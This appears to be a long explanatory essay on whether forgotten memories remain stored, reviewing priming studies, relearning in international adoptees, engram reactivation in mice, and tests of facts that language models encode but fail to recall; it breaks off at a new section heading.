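When people completed the fragments before the recognition test, completion and recognition were clearly related. After an hour, people completed 53% of the studied words they later recognised and only 27% of those they did not. Tulving and colleagues point out that completing a word gives people another chance to study it. People were also more likely to call a new word old if they had completed it (52%) than if they had not (21%), which supports this explanation. Neither order of testing shows clearly whether priming and recognition are related for individual words, so their different rates of forgetting are better evidence that the two can vary independently.

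### Priming after 17 years

In *Nonconscious Priming After 17 Years* (2006), David Mitchell describes mailing a test to people who had seen pictures in his laboratory for one to three seconds, 17 years before. They identified more fragments of those pictures than of new ones. People who had never seen any of the pictures found both sets equally hard, so the old pictures were not easier in themselves. Even participants who did not remember taking part in the original experiment showed this effect, called priming. Mitchell concluded that the memory system behind it is "invulnerable".

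*Replication and extension of long-term implicit memory* (2018) reports a similar result with 14 people who had seen words and pictures 11 to 14 years earlier. They showed priming with picture fragments and word fragments, but not when they completed word stems or named members of a category. Priming was similar in the ten people who remembered the original session and the four who did not. With only four people in one group, though, the study could have missed even a fairly large difference.

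A person may have no memory of visiting a laboratory and still find a picture they saw there familiar. *Our Amazing Ability to Recognize Images Seen Briefly 10 Years Later* (Neuroscience News, 2017) describes an experiment in which people recognised drawings at better than chance after about 12 years, although they had seen each one for only a few seconds in total. Mainly the youngest participants did so, and mainly with drawings they had seen three times. Similarly, in *Very Long-Lasting Priming in Picture Naming*, people named old pictures faster than new ones after 6 to 48 weeks, but they could still recognise some of the old ones.

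These results are good evidence that a glimpse of a picture can leave a trace that lasts more than a decade, but weaker evidence that priming outlasts every other kind of memory.

### Forgotten first languages

Children adopted into families abroad start to forget words of their first language within months, and as adults they usually report remembering nothing of it.

In 2003 Christophe Pallier and colleagues looked for traces of Korean in adults who had been born in Korea and adopted by French families between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees could not recognise Korean when they heard it. In a brain scanner, they responded no differently to Korean sentences than to Polish ones, though they had never learned Polish, and their responses did not differ from those of native French speakers. Since some of the adoptees must have spoken Korean for years, this looked like real loss.

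Jeffrey Bowers, Sven Mattys and Suzanne Gage tested relearning instead. Their participants were native English speakers who had learned some Hindi or Zulu while living abroad as children. According to APS's *Use It or Lose It?*, the participants remembered none of the vocabulary, and the researchers trained them to distinguish pairs of speech sounds from the forgotten language. *Preserved Implicit Knowledge of a Forgotten Childhood Language* reports that participants under 40 learned to hear the differences, while young people with no childhood exposure did not. Participants over 40 did not improve either, perhaps because their memory traces had disappeared or because they were too old to relearn the sounds in the time available.

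Studies of adoptees found the same pattern. In *Rapid Reacquisition of Native Phoneme Contrasts after Disuse*, Singh, Liederman and colleagues (2011) tested eight children adopted from India into American families, along with other American children. Before training, neither group could hear the difference between two Indian speech sounds. After a short training session, the adopted children did better than the others.

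In *Early development of abstract language knowledge*, Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017) report a larger study of 29 adults adopted from Korea into Dutch-speaking families and 29 Dutch controls. Korean has three versions of the consonant "t", which are very hard for Dutch speakers to tell apart. Both groups did equally badly at first. Over 13 training sessions in 10 to 12 days, the adoptees learned faster, especially in the first half. Their pronunciation of the consonants also improved more, although the researchers had trained both groups only to hear the difference.

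The adoptees' advantage in training probably came from some knowledge of Korean. Growing up with two languages in succession might instead have made them better at hearing unfamiliar sounds in general, but a test in *Enhanced processing of a lost language* found no sign of this. The same people judged whether pairs of Korean or Japanese sounds were the same or different, and the adoptees did no better than the controls.

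Brain scans can reveal such knowledge without any training. In *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language*, Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014) studied children who had left China at an average age of about 13 months and had heard only French since. They scanned 48 girls aged 9 to 17 in total, according to McGill University's *Study has far-reaching implications for unconscious role of infant experiences*. In Chinese, the pitch of a syllable can change the meaning of a word. When the adoptees had to distinguish these tones, their brain activity resembled that of girls who spoke both Chinese and French, and differed from that of girls who had only ever known French.

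Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021), in *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, found a similar trace in 19 young adults adopted from China to Sweden. The participants watched a silent film while syllables played, and the researchers recorded the brain's automatic response to each change in sound. The adoptees and native Chinese speakers responded more strongly to a change of Chinese tone than to a change between two Swedish vowels. Swedish speakers showed no significant difference. The adoptees had lived in Sweden for more than 15 years and knew no Chinese, though some had visited China briefly or taken a few lessons in their first years at school.

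### Why some studies find a trace and others do not

Pallier and colleagues tested what the adoptees could recognise without any practice. Before practice, the adoptees in the Indian and Korean training studies also performed like everyone else, and their advantage appeared only when they began to relearn. This advantage may not last long. Choi and colleagues cite a study of people who had been learning Korean for about two years, in which adoptees heard the sounds no better than their classmates. The classmates had probably caught up by then.

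The studies also used different material. Pallier's participants heard whole sentences and did not have to tell individual sounds apart, whereas Pierce's and Norrman's heard sound contrasts that babies learn in their first year. An adult could remain somewhat sensitive to Chinese tones and still not understand a Chinese sentence. Pallier's group was also small, so a weak difference between responses to Korean and Polish could have gone undetected.

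Continued exposure may explain some of the more positive results. In *Holding on to Childhood Language Memory*, Oh, Jun and colleagues discuss an earlier study of English-speaking adults who had heard Hindi as infants and could still distinguish its sounds. They had grown up in Hindi-Canadian communities, where they may have kept hearing these sounds in accented English. Adoptees usually lose almost all contact with their birth language.

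Oh and colleagues explain the difference in the Bjorks' terms. They suggest that Pallier's adoptees probably had high storage strength for Korean but hardly any retrieval strength, because they had stopped hearing it. If so, the adoptees should relearn Korean faster than beginners. Later studies of other adoptees support this prediction. In Oh, Au and Jun (2009), for example, 12 adoptees in their second week of a Korean course identified some speech sounds better than 13 classmates who had never heard the language as children.

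Choi and colleagues found that adoptees who left Korea before six months of age benefited from training as much as those who left after 17 months. This result fits the theory less well, because several years of Korean should have left more storage strength than a few months. A defender of the theory could reply that babies learn the sounds of a language so early that later exposure adds little.

The same result limits what these studies can show about forgotten words. Five-month-old babies know hardly any words, so the adoptees who left at that age can only have kept something about the sounds. In a test of common childhood words, Choi's adoptees chose the right answer 46% of the time and the controls 48%. To find out whether words also survive, researchers would have to teach adoptees words they knew as children alongside words they did not, and see whether they learn the old ones faster.

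The lasting effect of an early language on the brain may not be a memory of that language. Pierce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language*, gave children a memory task in French. Children adopted from China did as well as those who had always spoken French, but the adopted children also used brain regions involved in cognitive control. Early exposure to Chinese had changed how they processed French, and this change could persist even if they had lost everything specific to Chinese.

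### Separate memory systems

Tulving and colleagues argued that priming depends on a different memory system from the one that records personal experiences. If both tests drew on the same system, they reasoned, scores on both should have fallen over the week. They also doubted that priming is a change in people's general knowledge of words, because it is weaker or absent when people hear a word at study and see it at test. They were therefore "tempted to think" that priming reflects some other, poorly understood system.

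The clearest support comes from patients with very little explicit memory. In *Intact Conceptual Priming in the Absence of Declarative Memory*, five memory-impaired patients studied words such as "tent" and "lemon". Five minutes later they were as likely as healthy people to say "tent" when asked for a word related to "canvas", and they showed normal priming when deciding whether a lemon is a fruit. Yet the two most severely amnesic patients recognised the studied words no better than chance.

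If priming and recall depend on separate systems, priming cannot show that the memory a person failed to recall is still stored. An amnesic patient who writes "chair" may have no record of reading the list, only a word-reading system that the list has slightly changed. Likewise, the adoptees' sensitivity to speech sounds would not be evidence that they still have any Korean words stored.

### Matching the test to the original experience

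Henry Roediger and others proposed that people do well on a test when it calls for the same mental processes as the original experience. This idea, called transfer-appropriate processing, extends encoding specificity from cues to processes. Completing a word fragment depends mostly on what the word looks like, while recall and recognition depend more on what it means.

Priming depends partly on how a word was presented. Roediger and Blaxton, in *Effects of varying modality, surface features, and retention interval on priming*, found more priming for words that people had read than for words they had heard, and more when the lettering at the test matched the lettering at study.

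Instructions can also change which processes people use. In *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Implicit and Explicit Tests*, people received fragments of words or pictures. When they simply had to complete the fragments, studying an item more than once did not help, nor did having seen a picture of something whose name they now had to complete. Both helped when other people used the same fragments to try to remember what they had studied. The cues were the same, so the difference must have come from what people did with them. Graf, Squire and Mandler's result would follow if amnesia mainly impairs the kind of processing that deliberate remembering requires.

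But amnesic patients also show normal priming on tests that depend on meaning. "Tent" does not look like "canvas", so patients who could no longer benefit from thinking about meaning should have shown no priming with that pair.

On this account, failure to recall an item is weak evidence that it is gone from storage, because another test might use processes that better match the original experience. But success on an implicit test may show only that part of the experience survived. A person who completes A--A--IN because she read ASSASSIN last week may have kept a trace of how the word looked but lost any record of when she saw it.

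### One memory with a noisier test

The simplest alternative is that there is only one memory and implicit tests are easier. A trace too weak for recall might still be enough when the person can see half of the letters. *Long-Term Memory in Amnesia* (Shimamura and Squire, 1988) reports that amnesic patients' memory for sentences after an hour resembled that of healthy people after one or two weeks, so at least their remaining explicit memory seems to be ordinary but weaker.

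But an easier test should only bring the patients' scores closer to normal. If their traces are weaker, they should still show less priming than other people.

Christopher Berry, David Shanks and colleagues have developed a mathematical version of the single-memory account. Each item has a strength *f*, which is higher on average if the person has studied it. That strength contributes to both tests:

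evidence for recognition = f + e₁

ease of identification = b + s × f + e₂

Here b is how easily the person would identify the item if *f* were zero, s is how much strength helps, and e₁ and e₂ are independent random noise. A person calls an item old if the evidence for it exceeds some criterion. Because the noise differs between the tests, they may identify an item easily but fail to recognise it, or the reverse. A single memory would also produce a weak relation between the two scores if identification depends mostly on things other than *f*, such as how common a word is or which letters are missing, so a weak relation does not prove that there are two memories.

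The model predicts that amnesic patients will show less priming than healthy people, but a small experiment could easily miss even a large impairment, so that the patients' priming appears normal. Suppose healthy people show 15 percentage points of priming and patients only 5, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 14 points (about what chance alone would produce if each person completed 24 old and 24 new items). An experiment with eight people in each group would find no significant difference about seven times in ten.

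In 2014 Berry, Shanks and colleagues tested this prediction with fragmented pictures. Amnesic patients did show less priming than a control group. They also identified pictures from less complete versions when they thought they had seen them before, whether or not they had, as the model predicts if one strength affects both tests.

Patients might also have a strong enough memory of an item to recognise it but be too cautious to say so. Earlier researchers had reported that patients receiving electroconvulsive therapy recognised more when encouraged to be less strict. Reber and Squire (1999), in *Relaxing decision criteria does not improve recognition memory in amnesic patients*, found no such benefit. This is consistent with Berry and Shanks's model, in which a looser criterion makes people accept more new items as well as more old ones.

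The different rates of forgetting are harder to explain with the model. In Tulving and colleagues' experiment, recognition fell over the week from 1.53 to 0.62 on d′, a standard measure of how well people can tell old items from new. If priming were proportional to the same strength, it should have fallen from 17 points to about 7, but it fell only to 14. The two patients with normal priming and no detectable recognition are also a problem for the model, because a strength of zero should produce no priming. Two patients are too few to settle the dispute, but their results are hard to attribute to an insensitive priming test, because the recognition test was the one that detected nothing.

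If the single-memory account is right, priming is direct evidence that some of the forgotten item is still in storage, because the same trace would support recall if it were stronger. Savings in relearning would also come from that trace. Neither would show that the whole item is intact and only out of reach. In this model, a person forgets because *f* has become weaker, and the equations do not separate how well she has stored an item from how easily she can reach it.

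## Reactivating memory cells in mice

When a cue fails to bring back a memory, a better one might still succeed. In mice, researchers can do without cues by switching on the cells that were active during learning. Richard Semon introduced the word "engram" in 1904 for the change that an experience leaves in a group of neurons. According to *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*, researchers largely gave up looking for engrams after Karl Lashley failed to find any in rat brains. Today, *engram cells* are neurons that are active during learning and bring back the memory when reactivated.

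### Labelling the cells and switching them on

Most of these experiments use fear memories. Researchers give a mouse a few mild shocks through the floor of a distinctive box. When they put it back in the box a day later, it freezes, and they measure how much of the time it stays still.

*How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* describes how researchers label the cells using *c-fos*, a gene that turns on in neurons that have just been active. The mice carry an added gene that makes neurons produce a protein called tTA when they turn on *c-fos*. The researchers inject a virus into the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, to deliver the gene for a light-sensitive channel. The tTA switches this gene on, except while the mouse is eating food that contains the drug doxycycline. The researchers remove the drug from the food about a day before training and put it back afterwards,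 so only neurons active in between make the channel. Some of these neurons will have responded to other things the mouse did that day.

Later, the researchers put the mouse in a different box and shine blue light into its brain through an optical fibre. The light makes the labelled cells fire. If the mouse freezes only while the light is on, activating those cells has probably brought back its fear.

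### Silent engrams

In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used this method on mice with amnesia. Right after training, they injected the mice with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* reports that the dose was moderate. It kept synapses (the connections between neurons) from strengthening but still let the cells make the light-sensitive channel.

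A day later, the drugged mice froze much less in the training box than mice given salt water. The day after that, in a different box, light made both groups freeze equally. When the drugged mice then went back to the training box, they still had amnesia. Light did not cause freezing in mice that had visited the training box without being shocked. It also had no effect when the researchers had disrupted learning by silencing another part of the hippocampus during training, so the method does not produce fear where no memory has formed.

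In *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017) gave the name "silent engram" to a memory that light can bring back but natural cues cannot. They tested separate groups of 8 to 12 mice two, five and eight days after training. Light made the drugged mice freeze at every delay, but the training box did not bring back a normal memory.

However, a silent engram takes stronger light to reactivate than a normal one. At a quarter of full laser power, light brought back the memory in nine control mice but not in eight drugged mice. At half and three-quarters power, it worked in both groups.

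Roy and colleagues argue that a memory is stored in the pattern of connections between engram cells, and that stronger synapses only help natural cues reach it. When they blocked the labelled cells' output to the next part of the hippocampus, light no longer caused freezing. Blocking the main input to those cells made no difference. This shows that the cells' signal has to reach the next region for light to cause freezing, but that would be true wherever the memory was stored.

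Studies of the connections between engram cells have produced conflicting results. *Protein Synthesis Blockade Prevents Fear Memory Reactivation* reports that fear conditioning increased the density of synapses between engram cells in the hippocampus and the amygdala, a region important for fear. But *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025), which used electron microscopy to reconstruct a pathway within the hippocampus, found no strong tendency for cells active during learning to connect preferentially with one another.

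Roy and colleagues also brought the memory back without light, which is better evidence that it survived. Engram cells in drugged mice had fewer dendritic spines, the small bumps on which neurons receive signals. The researchers made these cells overproduce an active form of PAK1, a protein that promotes spine growth. Five days after training, the number of spines was back to normal, and the treated mice froze more in the training box than untreated mice with amnesia. Each group had 15 mice, and mice without amnesia froze 34% of the time. The improvement was specific to the training box, and since the protein contains no information about the box, the brain must have kept some.

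Researchers disagree about why natural cues fail. According to *Rehebbilitating Memory*, a second dose of the drug that caused the amnesia can reverse it if given shortly before the test. The drugged state may therefore be a missing cue, as in other cases of state-dependent memory. On this view, the memory also survives, but it is inaccessible because that cue is missing, not because spines were lost.

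### When light fails too

Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026) reported in *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall* that a more complete block of protein synthesis prevents recall triggered by light as well as natural recall. They gave mice salt water, anisomycin, or anisomycin plus a second blocker, cycloheximide, then shone light on the fibres that run from engram cells in the hippocampus to the amygdala.

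| Injection after training | Mice | Freezing in the training box | Freezing when the light was on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt water | 9 | Normal | Yes |
| Anisomycin | 8 | Impaired | Yes |
| Both blockers | 7 | Impaired | No significant freezing |

The p-values for the first two groups (.0039 and .0078) are the lowest the statistical test can give with nine and eight animals, so every mouse in those groups froze more with the light on. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, blocking protein synthesis for six hours also stopped light from triggering recall.

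Kim and colleagues suggest that a single dose of anisomycin stops synapses between engram cells from growing but lets new ones form, whereas a stronger block prevents both. If so, silent and lost memories may result from different degrees of the same damage. They did not test this explanation directly. The labelling also depends on newly made protein, so the stronger block may have left fewer cells that could respond to light.

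### Forgetting without a drug

Drug-induced amnesia may have little in common with ordinary forgetting. Young mice are a more natural case because they forget quickly, much as people forget their first years.

Guskjolen, Kenney and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery of "Lost" Infant Memories in Mice*, trained mice at 17 days old. The mice froze as much as adults a day later but hardly at all after a month. The researchers permanently labelled cells active during training so that they could reactivate them with light long afterwards. Light brought back freezing 15, 30 and 90 days after training, in experiments with 24, 17 and 13 mice, including controls that received no light. It had no effect when the labelled cells had instead been active in the home cage or in a different, harmless box. When the memory returned, cells labelled during training also became active again in other parts of the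 hippocampus and, at the longer delays, in parts of the cortex.

Another laboratory found the same in *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*. Light made 63-day-old mice freeze if they had received shocks in the box at 17 days old, but not if they had only visited it.

Autore, O'Leary and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Expression of Engrams by Retroactive Interference*, studied how new learning interferes with an earlier memory. Mice spent ten minutes with a pair of identical objects in one box and, an hour later, were given a different pair in a second box. The next day they were put back in the first box with one object from each pair. Mice usually explore an object more when it is out of place, and those that had not had the second session spent more time on the object from the second pair. The mice that had had both sessions explored the two objects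 equally, and fewer of their engram cells for the first box became active.

Just before the test, the researchers gave some of the mice with interference a five-minute reminder.

| Reminder | Mice | Explored the out-of-place object more |
|---|---|---|
| Original objects in the original box | 8 | Yes |
| Original objects only | 9 | No |
| Original box only | 9 | No |
| Original objects in a neutral box, with light | 9 | Yes |
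| Original objects in a neutral box, without light | 8 | No |

Activating the engram cells for the first box with light could therefore serve as a reminder in place of the box itself. Much of what interference had made inaccessible was still stored, as it was when Tulving and Psotka gave people category names. But the reminder could also change the memory. After five minutes with a false pairing of object and box, mice behaved as if they had learned that pairing originally.

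In *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, O'Leary, Bruckner and colleagues (2024) studied forgetting that occurred with time alone. Mice spent more time with a new object than with one they had seen the day before, but after two weeks they explored both about equally. Reactivating the memory cells with three minutes of light just before the test restored the preference for the new object. The light was off during the test, so it could not have driven the behaviour directly.

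This result is weaker than those from the fear experiments. Only 8 mice received light and 11 did not, and the difference between the groups was barely significant (p = .04). The mice without light also tended to prefer the new object (p = .10), so they may not have completely forgotten the old one.

A five-minute reminder an hour before the test also worked. Five minutes with the objects was too short for untrained mice to form a memory that lasted an hour. But it may be long enough to repair a weakened memory, so this result is ambiguous, as are savings in relearning.

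O'Leary and colleagues describe forgetting as a kind of learning, in which a mouse gradually stops expecting the object. In their model, the strength E of the link between the object and its surroundings changes at each step by

change in E = α × (x − E)

where x is 1 if the object is there and 0 if it is not, and α is the learning rate. They estimated α at 0.07 for mice in ordinary cages when an expected object is absent. The link then loses 7% of its strength at each step, and about half is left after ten. They interpret a low E as poor access to an intact memory, but a trace that decayed by 7% at each step would produce the same curve. The model has only one strength, so its fit to the data cannot show which of the two is happening.

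### Signs of real loss

In O'Leary's experiment, mice tested two weeks after training had fewer and smaller spines on their engram cells than mice tested after one day. Whether this is a loss of storage depends on what the spines do. If the strength of the synapses is part of the memory, some of the memory was lost, but if spines mostly provide access to it, as Roy and colleagues propose, the memory could still be stored.

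Hardt, Nader and Nadel revived decay as an explanation of forgetting in 2013. They think that the brain actively removes memories. Ronald Davis and Yi Zhong argued similarly in 2017 that signals in the brain continually wear memory traces away. One protein involved in this signalling is Rac1, which helps to reshape cells.

*Rac1 Impairs Forgetting-Induced Cellular Plasticity in Mushroom Body Output Neurons* reports an experiment in which fruit flies received shocks together with an odour. This training weakened the response of certain neurons to the odour. When the flies then received 12 more shocks, which make them forget, the response returned to its original level within minutes. The response stayed weak in flies with a defective form of Rac1.

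As proof that a memory is lost, Michael Davis asked for evidence that every change made by learning had returned to its original state. This result comes close to that, but the experiment measured only one of the changes.

O'Leary and colleagues found that blocking Rac1 after training preserved the object memory for two weeks, while activating it sped up forgetting. They think Rac1 controls access to the memory. Researchers could test whether Rac1 also destroys memories by shining light on the engram cells of mice that forgot because of the Rac1 activator.

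Microglia, immune cells that may help to remove synapses, may contribute to forgetting. The Transmitter reports that blocking their activity let some infant memories persist in mice, but this result also leaves open whether the cells erase memories or make them harder to reach.

Interference may also damage a memory that has not yet stabilised. In *Proactive and retroactive interference with associative memory consolidation in the snail Lymnaea*, pond snails lost one association with food after learning a second. Blocking the second memory did not bring back the first, as it should have if the second had only been hiding it. An, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting*, found that mice forgot where an object had been if they explored somewhere new soon after learning, but not if they did so later. In the mice that forgot, the pattern of cells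 active together had changed. This fits Wixted's view that new experiences disrupt memories before they stabilise. However, the researchers inferred the forgetting from natural recall, and reactivating the cells with light might have recovered more.

### How much of a memory comes back

The experimenters' label is itself a record of the experience, because it marks the neurons in the dentate gyrus that were active during training. Light activates those cells directly, whereas a natural cue would have to activate them without the label's help. Freezing under the light therefore shows that a path from the cells to fear has survived, but it doesn't show that the mouse could ever reactivate them without the light.

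Freezing also reveals little about what the mouse remembers. A mouse that freezes in an unfamiliar box may be recalling the training box in detail or may only be afraid. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes how researchers can even create a false memory by activating engram cells while something new happens to the animal.

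Ryan and Tonegawa's group used this technique to test whether details survive amnesia. They labelled cells while mice explored a harmless box, then gave some of the mice anisomycin. Later they activated the cells while shocking the mice in a different box. Both the drugged and undrugged mice then froze in the first box, where they had never received a shock, but not in another box. The drugged mice must have kept enough information to tell the two boxes apart. Autore's mice also needed more than a general feeling of fear, because they had to know which object belonged in which box.

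But a mouse needs little detail to tell two boxes or two objects apart, and finer details can disappear while the rest of the memory survives. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* reviews evidence that new neurons growing in the hippocampus gradually make engrams less specific, so a mouse comes to fear similar places too. When researchers prevented new neurons from growing, the memories stayed precise.

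A damaged engram may respond normally if the stimulation is strong enough, so O'Leary and colleagues go too far in concluding that the forgotten engram was intact because light brought the memory back. Roy's drugged mice froze as much as the others under strong light and differed only under weak light. A better test would be to train mice to fear one of two very similar boxes, wait until they had forgotten, and restore the memory with the weakest light that works. If the mice then froze in both boxes, the fear would have survived, but the detail that distinguished the boxes would still be missing.

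## Language models that hold facts they do not produce

Researchers can reactivate a mouse's memory only if they labelled the right cells when the memory formed. A language model is easier to study because researchers can read every weight and ask the same question thousands of times. But they cannot look up a fact in the weights, so they still have to infer from indirect tests whether the model stores a fact it does not produce.

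A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes the trained model as an associative memory. The subject of a fact and the attribute in question form a key, and the weights link this key to the answer. This link can exist but be too weak for the model to produce the answer. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 30% and a wrong one has 40%, a program that always picks the most probable token will never produce the right one.

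### Facts that return in their original wording

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and had it continue the text. In another version, the passage ended with a question. To test whether the model knew the fact, they asked four differently worded questions without the passage, two asking for the club and two for the band.

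The models answered each question eight times and passed it if more than half of the gradable answers were right. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of the questions with the passage. It counted as known only if the model passed all four of the other questions.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25% to 33% when they answered without writing out reasoning first, and 11% or 12% even with reasoning. Larger models mainly stored more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion, while recall failures became more common.

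These definitions would produce a gap between encoding and recall even if both kinds of test were equally hard. Suppose a model has a 92% chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and that the results are independent. It will pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time, but four out of four only 72% of the time. By these definitions, it has encoded nearly everything but cannot recall 28%. Real results are not independent, since a model that can answer one question about Oasis can probably answer another, so the definitions should explain less of the gap than this. Some of the gap also remains under the milder standard of counting questions in only one direction. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when only the questions in the original direction counted, and 74% when only the reversed ones did.

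The passage is also a very strong cue. Passages average 116 words and closely resemble the model's training text, so under encoding specificity they should work better than a bare question. But they may also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that should be hard to guess from the passage and allowed no reasoning on this test. Testing the models on equally detailed passages about invented facts could measure how much guessing remains, much as Tulving and Pearlstone used published norms to estimate lucky guesses.

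Comparisons between facts are more convincing because the definitions stay the same. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from Wikipedia's most visited pages and 94.5% of those from its least visited ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of those from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Almost every model found reversed questions harder when it had to produce the answer, but no harder when it could choose from four options. The models had therefore stored something about the link in both directions, though choosing an answer requires less information than producing one.

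### What written reasoning adds

By reasoning in writing, models designed to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with 5% to 20% of those that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models reach facts they have already stored. The difference is large, but the models were probably closer to answering correctly on the encoded facts before they reasoned. A model might have already passed three of the four questions about an encoded fact and needed only a little help with the last, whereas it had failed both tests with the passage for every fact that was not encoded.

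Recalling such simple facts doesn't require working anything out, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The extra computation must have helped, since the repeated sentence contains no information. Real reasoning helped more, and it often listed related facts. The researchers removed any statement that gave away the answer, then supplied the remaining facts to the model with reasoning switched off. This restored most of the benefit.

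The model thus seems to generate its own cues, much as Tulving and Pearlstone's students could remember unprompted that a list had included weapons. Wrong final answers were more common when the reasoning contained invented facts, so the cues can also mislead.

Training can also make answers easier to reach. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers to one set of questions and tested them on facts that the training had not covered. One model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 21% to 34%. Before training, it could usually produce the same facts if it had 256 attempts, so the training seems to have made answers it could already give more likely. The more often a right answer had appeared among 128 attempts before training, the more likely the model was to give it afterwards. Some right answers among so many attempts will be guesses, but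 guessing alone would not explain the rise in single-attempt accuracy.

### Giving the first token of the answer

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried a much smaller cue than a Wikipedia passage. They wrote the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue, as one might give a friend the first sound of a name she can't recall. Their main results cover only answers of at least two tokens, because the cue would give away a one-token answer in full.

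Across 16 models and three sets of English questions, supplying the correct first token fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors. The share was between 40% and 50% in all but the three weakest models, whatever the model's size. Supplying a random token made every model less accurate. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a general opening phrase made no difference.

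These checks show that the cue has to be the right one, but the right first token also narrows down the possible answers. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without ever having known it. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two that ask for a city. They used only questions for which the right first token was not among the model's likely first tokens, and in the main comparison the right and wrong tokens were about equally probable. For each question, the model continued from the first token of the correct answer and from the first token of the paired question's answer. Every token was right for one question and wrong for the other, so an unusually helpful token could not favour the right or the wrong tokens overall.

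| Model | Answer changed after the right token | Answer changed after the wrong token | More confident after the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

The models followed wrong tokens as readily as right ones, so a changed answer is not evidence that a model had stored the fact. But they continued more confidently from the right token in 60% to 67% of cases, a real but modest preference given that chance would produce 50%. If a model always preferred the right token when it had stored the fact, and otherwise preferred each token half the time, these figures would mean that it had stored 20% to 33% of the facts. The true share could be higher, because a model may not always prefer the right token when it has stored the fact only weakly. It could be lower,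 because the right token may lead to a name that suits the question even if the model has not stored the fact.

Reasoning without any cue reached many of the same answers. When Llama 3.1 8B made 16 attempts with written reasoning, at least one was correct for 77% of the errors that the first token had corrected. This overlap is less impressive than it first appears, because at least one attempt was also correct for 59% of all the model's errors.

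Sok and colleagues also had the same model try 36 possible first characters and keep the continuation it scored highest. The candidates included a correct answer for two thirds of the questions, but the search improved accuracy only slightly because the model was usually more confident in its original wrong answer, a pattern that resembles blocking in human memory.

### Answers ranked first but never produced

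Some stored answers may be so improbable that a model practically never produces them. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such answers in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each of about 1,700 questions, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured how often a scoring method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one.

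Some of the methods used only the model's output probabilities. Another used a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained on other questions to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. On average the probe scored 40% higher than the best output-based method, though the advantage was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

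One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The model's most probable answer was BMW, which makes an engine also called the B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, although that name never appeared among the 1,000 answers.

All 1,000 answers were wrong for 56% of the questions, and the probe picked out the correct answer in about one in six of these cases. A random ranking would do as well only if there were about five different wrong answers, and with 50 it would succeed about 2% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a thousand attempts to name the author of an obscure book probably yield far more than five different names.

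The probe might instead respond to the form of an answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write out logical conclusions. Ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Short names vary less in such features, but the correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues added came from a database and may have looked different from the models' own.

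Villuri and colleagues also show that knowledge missing from a model's answers can still be present in its output probabilities. They asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and it answered "yes" every time, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A probe gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one 96% of the time. But the model's own preference for "yes" over "no" was also stronger for the valid conclusion 89% of the time, though never weak enough for an invalid one to produce a "no". Requiring a stronger preference before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without a probe. This was a test of logic, not of remembered facts, but it shows why researchers need to compare a probe with the output probabilities, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

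Another check is to train a probe on a different model's internal activity. If that probe predicts the first model's errors equally well, the original probe may only be detecting which questions are hard. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) makes this comparison on questions where the models disagree. Probes trained on a model's own activity predicted its errors better than probes trained on another model's in factual tasks, but not in mathematical reasoning, which supports the view that probes can detect stored facts.

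### Facts that seem to disappear during further training

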